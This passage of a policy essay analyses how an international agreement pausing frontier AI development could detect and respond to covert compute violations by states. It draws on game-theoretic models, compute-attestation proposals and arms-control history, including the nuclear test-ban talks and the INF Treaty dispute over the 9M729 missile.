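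In the model, catching up with the leader also counts as decisive, which is questionable. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it for something important, such as an attack.

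Gan also assumes that monitoring never raises false alarms. Real inspectors would raise some, and confirming the true ones would use up part of the warning time. The larger problem is that the response is to restart the race, which would not reassure people who fear losing control of AI.

### When the model is finished before anyone knows

For people who fear the dangerous model itself, detection must come before the violator has one, whatever the leader's position. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". Companies could still fix the software that the model might attack, and the other parties could try to deny the violator the hardware to run many copies, but it would be too late to prevent the model from existing.

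Large clusters make this failure more likely because they finish sooner. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If inspectors visited every suspicious building exactly every 30 days, a state could start the run just after one visit and finish a day before the next. Unpredictable visits would be better, but if they averaged one every 30 days, there would still be a 38% chance of no visit during the run. A visit halfway through would leave about two weeks to do everything else before the run ended, and the violator might already have copied a partly trained model.

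Daley proposes monitoring the training itself. Through attestation, chips could produce cryptographic evidence of how they are being used without revealing the developer's secrets. Daley also wants inspectors to be able to challenge suspicious activity quickly, and wants consequences to escalate, for example from closer inspection to loss of market access.

On declared chips, this could shorten detection from months to days. In the eight-month example, it would remove most of the four months for detection. The other four months would fit within the 5.74-month window at month 24, but not within a 29-day training run, so the operator of a large declared cluster would have to suspend the run as soon as an alarm sounded and wait for the investigation. Baker and colleagues would use temporary shutdowns only after other enquiries had failed, which seems too slow for runs that finish in weeks. An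 innocent developer would lose little more than some computing time, since it can resume the run from a saved copy.

Attestation doesn't cover chips that inspectors don't know exist. A state that expected monitors to catch a forbidden run at a declared site would have more reason to use a hidden one. Monitoring the amount of training would also miss capability gains from better algorithms or longer reasoning.

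Daley adds that faster monitoring can make an agreement harder to accept. A stream of reports about chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A state that feared this would restrict the reports, and its rivals would then doubt its compliance more and demand more access. Daley considers it still conjecture whether monitors facing a determined government can separate evidence of compliance from these secrets. If the technology worked, monitoring during training would prevent late detection at declared sites, but a covert project could still finish before anyone noticed it.

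### When the leader cheats

The leading country could also cheat, which might leave the follower even less time to respond. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. This is hard to defend, because the leader's research also speeds up as it gets more chips.

Gan tests an alternative in which a breakout by the leader is decisive once the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in the first 12 months without a pause. The leader has to make all of this progress through its own research, since nobody is ahead of it to learn from. After a year of compliance, its research capacity has doubled, and it needs 7.02 months to make this progress. After two years, it needs 3.86 months, while a cheating follower needs 5.74 months to catch up. Under this assumption, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

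The result depends on how large a lead is decisive. If the leader had to complete all 18 months of progress from the bottom of Gan's scale to the top, the follower's window would run out first, and the date would stay at month 18.9. If the leader needed less than about 15.5 months of progress, its own window would run out first. Nobody knows how large a lead is decisive, so the parties would be unwise to assume that the leader's window is longer.

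The follower's response to cheating may also be weaker than the leader's. The leader can restart while it is still ahead, but the follower has to restart from behind, after the leader may already have used the extra months to widen the gap. Gan's main example gives both countries an equal share of control in a renewed race, which probably overstates the follower's share. If the leader would win 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement fails after month 10.8.

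If 12 months of progress is decisive, the eight-month response comes too late for any breakout that the leader starts after about month nine of the pause, compared with about month 14 for a cheating follower. Monitoring during training could cut the response to four months, but by month 24 even that would be slightly too slow.

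## Who decides, and how the tests combine

The four tests can produce conflicting results for the same violation. A state with 100,000 chips in crates, for example, has enough hardware to build something dangerous but is months away from using it. Governments still need a single verdict, because they must either respond or wait.

### Three rules

Under an any-test rule, a violation would be significant if it met any one of the four tests, while an all-tests rule would require it to meet all four. A timing rule would instead use the amount of compute, the capability that the parties fear and the steps still to complete to calculate the breakout time. The violation would be significant if the other parties needed longer than that to respond.

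Comparing them takes some figures. Suppose the parties believe that the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, and that their response again takes eight months, including four for detection. They might then define the tests as follows:

- Quantity: the state has hidden at least 7,900 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, or has already secretly performed that much computation.
- Capability: the project could produce a model more dangerous than any that the public can already use.
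- Readiness: the project could have its model in use within three months.
- Warning time: the project would finish before the response took effect.

### Four invented cases

A state is using 1,000 hidden chips to train a copy of a model that anyone can download. The run takes 10^25 FLOP, or about ten months, and is a few weeks from its end. Because it is nearly finished, the project meets the readiness and warning tests, so the any-test rule counts it as significant. The all-tests rule does not, since the cluster is small and the copy adds no danger. The timing rule doesn't either, because it measures the time to a dangerous model, regardless of what the state is training now. A thousand chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the state could wait two years for better methods and finish in about three years total, which is still much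 longer than eight months.

Another state has 100,000 chips in storage, which meets the tests of quantity and capability but not readiness. If the state has a suitable building, it might need four months to install the chips, one to reach 10^26 FLOP and two to prepare the model for use. An eight-month response would then come a month too late. Without a building, installation might take a year, and the response would arrive with seven months to spare. The stored chips don't count under the all-tests rule in either case, which is the rule's main defect. If the parties wait until a project is three months from use, their response will be five months late.

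These times assume that inspectors have a chance of noticing the chips from the moment the state hides them. But inspectors might see nothing until the state switched the chips on. The project would then be three months from completion, even if the state had spent a year on the building.

In the next case, the state has already finished a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 hidden chips, then dispersed them, keeping the model and a hundred chips to run it. This is significant under all three rules. But if the quantity test covered only the chips a state still holds, the violation would be insignificant under the all-tests rule because the state had dispersed most of its chips, even though it kept a dangerous model.

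Finally, a state has 200 sites with 100 chips each, which work together at half the efficiency of a single cluster. The sites would reach 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months, and the state would have a usable model two months later. If inspectors had a 2% chance of finding any given site in a year, they would find the first one after about three months on average. On its own, that site would need 79 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so it would be insignificant under any of the rules. That verdict would change only if the inspectors realised that the site belonged to a group. To leave three months for decision and action before the model was usable, they would have to realise this within about five and a half months of finding the first site.

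| Hidden project | Any-test rule | All-tests rule | Timing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips copying a public model | Significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| 100,000 chips in storage | Significant | Not significant | Significant if a building is ready |
| Finished model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Significant | Significant, if past computation counts | Significant |
| 200 linked sites of 100 chips | Significant, if added together | Not significant until almost finished | Significant if inspectors are slow to link the sites |

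Under the any-test rule, almost every violation counts as significant, so the rule is a poor basis for sanctions but a reasonable one for asking questions. The timing rule is the best guide to whether a response is necessary. It is also closest to Nitze's definition, which requires detection early enough to deny the violator the benefit of the violation.

Its main weakness is that every input is an estimate. If analysts think there is a 30% chance that the state with stored chips has a building ready, there is a 30% chance that the response will come too late, and the parties still have to decide whether they can accept that. The verdict also depends on how quickly the parties can respond. If they could respond in five months instead of eight, the stored chips would not be significant even with a building. A verdict can also become outdated, because in Gan's model a violator needs less time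 as a pause goes on.

### Who makes the judgement

The United States and the Soviet Union each judged the other's compliance. According to Podvig and Woolf, the two countries' treaties created no independent organisation to settle disputes or enforce the rules. The treaties did set up joint commissions, where the two sides could exchange information and work out technical solutions, such as the red box that distinguished Russia's RS-24 missile. Neither side could outvote the other, and if talks failed, the state that objected could only accept the violation or respond to it, if necessary by leaving the treaty.

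A technical body can gather evidence more impartially than governments can, but governments usually make the final decision. IAEA inspectors report what they find, and a board of 35 member states decides whether a country has broken its obligations. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider a third-party monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying, and warn that a state may suspect the monitor of bias or fear that its rival's spies will infiltrate it.

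Proposals for AI agreements only partly settle who decides whether a violation is significant, and how. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and some other proposals set numerical caps, which define a breach but do not rank breaches by harm. In Gan's model, each country decides for itself whether to restart development. Baker and colleagues describe how an investigation could escalate from questions to partial penalties. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, proposes that a jointly governed secretariat compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access when something looks wrong. The parties would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow, but he does not suggest a figure. He also writes that no technical protocol can determine who should judge ambiguous evidence.

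The timing rule suggests dividing the work between a technical body and governments. The technical body could estimate how many chips are missing, what they could produce and how soon, and governments would decide how much risk of a late response they could tolerate. Podvig and Woolf's experience with joint commissions supports this division, since they think such bodies work best when they concentrate on establishing the facts. A government could still reject an estimate it disliked.

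### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

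Suppose there were a hundred unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who visited three sites at random would have a 3% chance of including the right one, and visiting seven would give them a 7% chance. If other intelligence narrowed the candidates to ten, the chances would be 30% and 70%. Scientists could estimate how many tremors would look suspicious, but they could not say whether a 30% chance was enough.

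The record mostly supports Daley. In a letter to Khrushchev in December 1962, President Kennedy said the United States had already reduced its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten. His administration disagreed about how many it needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department publication. But technical progress also had some influence. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that, as detection improved, the chief American negotiator had suggested that international control stations might become unnecessary.

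The two sides never resolved this disagreement. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors, but not underground.

### How fear of spying raises the standard

Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither would have to stop developing AI. Each country would join only if it valued warning of the other's progress more than the chance to surprise the other, so a leader who expected a permanent advantage would have no reason to sign.

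His argument starts from Coe and Vaynman's finding that inspections reveal more than compliance. In their model, one state might arm secretly while another monitors it. The attempt succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it does not succeed, the monitors detect it with probability τ. The agreement can offer the first state a reward worth up to S, which that state loses if it succeeds or the monitors catch it. Success would bring a gain of G, and the attempt costs k. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state can be expected to comply if:

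(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 5, G is 30 and k is 0.5. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitors need at least a 44% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 15%, they need at least 76%. A violator that can break out faster therefore requires closer monitoring.

But the monitors also learn military secrets. Above some level of access, their government would gain more by using those secrets to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If that level corresponded to a detection probability of 60%, the two states could reach a deal if the chance of success was 10%, but not if it was 15%.

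Coe and Vaynman think this explains much of Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took his obstruction of inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

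How much sensitive information an inspection exposes depends on the technology. Daley cites *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which contrasts easily recognised missile silos with fermenters that may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons in factories full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places data centres between the two. They are conspicuous, but one cluster may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence agency.

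The last part of the argument comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence limits the range of sensible standards, but politicians choose among them. During the test-ban debates, everyone knew that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science alone did not dictate either side's standard.

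Daley concludes that these problems make one another worse. When a government restricts access for fear of spying, opponents of the agreement in the rival country use the remaining doubt to demand stricter verification. That requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI may speed up this cycle, because a system that can find a forbidden training run in routine records can also find other secrets there. A state must also consider what future systems will be able to infer from the records its rival keeps today.

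Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gallagher about the role of domestic politics. They think politics causes trouble only because governments that fear spying refuse the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. If they are right, a way to inspect without exposing secrets would remove most of the difficulty. On Gallagher's account, some opponents would still find another objection. The 1963 talks don't settle which view is right, because the Soviet Union complained about espionage and American officials also disagreed among themselves.

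The INF negotiations show that the process can also run in reverse. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and settled for less access, including a sensor at one missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of others. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders meanwhile decided their generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic incompetence, and became less afraid of inspections. So the danger Daley identified is real but does not doom every agreement.

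### Daley's remedies

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means monitors can separate evidence of compliance from other information. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before the system is used, experts should measure how much it leaks when monitors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data. Recent work Daley cites has reduced such leaks, but only in six narrow verification tasks. Filters also can't control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

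He also wants independent experts to test claims that a state could evade detection. The tests would use agreed assumptions, and their funding and margins of error would be made public. A panel with security clearances would handle the sensitive work, so that the tests did not show states how to cheat. Such testing would make it harder for opponents to revive an objection that experts had already tested, but it would achieve little if the governments distrusted the panel.

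Joint testing could begin before negotiations do. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process, and suggests short rounds of testing that could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. He expects all these measures to slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

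Agreeing on the timing rule in advance might slow it further. An opponent who described a hidden cluster of 100 chips would then have to explain how it could produce a dangerous system before anyone could respond. Without an agreed rule, the mere possibility of such a cluster could discredit the agreement.

### The 9M729 missile

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty helps show whether governments can judge a legal breach separately from its military significance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, in 2008 Russia began testing a new cruise missile, which the United States later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence concluded that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and then less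 than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher on land. Neither kind of test looked illegal alone, but together they implied a land-based missile of forbidden range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far.

The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. Some members of Congress suspected the administration had kept quiet to protect New START. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible, said the evidence had accumulated only gradually. This explains the delay before 2011 better than the delay after it. Russia reportedly deployed the missile in December 2016, so the United States had about five years between reaching its conclusion and the deployment.

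American officials disagreed about how much the missile mattered. Jim Mattis, the incoming Secretary of Defense, said in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a significant military advantage. That July, General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, said that Russia gained no advantage in Europe given where it had put the missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Can Respond to Russian Violations Without Breaking INF Treaty*. Senator John McCain called the deployment a significant military threat to American forces in Europe and to NATO, PBS reported. Selva and Mattis had a reasonable case, because Russia could already reach the same targets with other weapons, a point Henry Kissinger had made about Soviet missiles in 1988.

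The treaty still ended on 2 August 2019. President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. Russia offered to display the missile, but the United States insisted that Russia destroy it, because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it on the ground.

Selva gave one reason why a militarily minor breach might still matter when he said that failure to enforce the treaty "renders all other agreements less compelling". Failure to enforce a compute agreement would have the same effect if a state openly kept 1,000 undeclared chips, even if it used them only to forecast the weather. Governments therefore need some response to insignificant breaches too.

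The missile was only part of the reason the treaty collapsed. Podvig and Woolf think that by the end neither government was in a position to defend it. During the Krasnoyarsk dispute, both governments had wanted to save arms control and had agreed on the basic facts about the radar. In the missile dispute, Washington never gave Moscow its evidence that the missiles in the two sets of tests were identical, and the treaty's commission did not discuss the matter until late 2016.

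Washington may have had good reasons for secrecy. Coe and Vaynman mention research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on how a state that publishes evidence of cheating can lose its ability to detect the next case. If a government learned about a hidden cluster from an engineer who worked there, it might be unable to prove the violation without exposing the engineer. The parties could let a small panel see such evidence, but they would need to trust it in the same way as Daley's panel.

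### Whether to announce the threshold

If the parties announce how large a violation they would treat as significant, potential violators know what to expect, and domestic opponents find it harder to keep raising the standard. But a state may treat the announced number as an allowance. If the number is 7,900 chips, the state may hide 7,000 and expect nothing worse than a complaint.

Keeping the figure secret would make this calculation harder. Suppose a state thinks its rival's threshold for responding is either 4,000 or 10,000 hidden chips, but does not know which. A cautious government would stay below 4,000, but a reckless one might gamble on 10,000 and cause a crisis neither side wanted. Secrecy would also let a government change its threshold to suit its politics, and its rivals might not believe it had one.

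The IAEA has published its significant quantities for decades, but diverting a smaller amount, such as seven kilograms of plutonium, is still a violation. A compute agreement could likewise keep a low legal limit, such as 16 chips, alongside a much higher threshold for a severe response. Inspectors would investigate anything above the legal limit, and a state that hid 7,000 chips would risk penalties even if it stayed below the higher threshold.

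Publishing the timing rule would be better than publishing a permanent number of chips. If a response took eight months, the parties could tolerate about 12,000 hidden chips at first, but only 4,000 a year later if algorithms improved threefold. They could announce the current figure each year while keeping secret how likely each detection method is to find a site of a given size. A potential violator would then know roughly what would bring a severe response but not how much it could safely hide. However, governments would have to keep lowering a figure that some already found inconvenient.

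### Matching the response to the violation

A response has to take effect before the violator finishes, and it should do as little damage as possible if the accusation is false. In the earlier example with imperfect detection methods, an alarm meant a 54% chance that the state was cheating. A government that imposed sanctions after every such alarm would punish an innocent state almost half the time.

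| Response | Where it is most useful | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Ambiguous evidence, or a small cluster far from dangerous use | The state may delay or refuse |
| Suspended benefits, such as market access | A confirmed violation with months left | Sanctions may work too slowly |
| Resumed development | A rival close to taking the lead | It restarts the race |
| Sabotage | A dangerous project that nothing else can stop in time | It may start a war |

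Closer inspection would be enough for the 1,000 chips that are copying a public model, since the state could declare them and accept monitoring. Discovering one of the 200 linked sites would justify random inspections across the country to find out how many others there were. The 100,000 stored chips require a faster response if a building is ready for them. The other parties could give the state a few days to move the chips to a monitored site, and suspend trade benefits if it refused.

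Governments can also prepare in advance to resume development. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017), Selva said that the United States could begin research and development on intermediate-range missiles without breaking the INF Treaty. The equivalent for AI would be to keep a research team and a data centre ready for a restart that the agreement still forbids. This would shorten the time needed to respond, but a suspicious rival might see it as preparation for cheating.

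Sabotage could be much faster than sanctions, but only if the other parties knew where the chips were and the state had not already copied a finished model elsewhere. Sanctions, air strikes and an arms race would have very different effects on a compute agreement, although they are interchangeable in Coe and Vaynman's model because each is a costly way to preserve the balance of power. If a state expected its rivals to sabotage its data centres, it would see every inspection as a way for them to choose targets, much as Saddam did when inspectors asked to visit his palaces. It would allow fewer inspections, and its rivals would take longer to detect the violations that the threat was supposed to deter.
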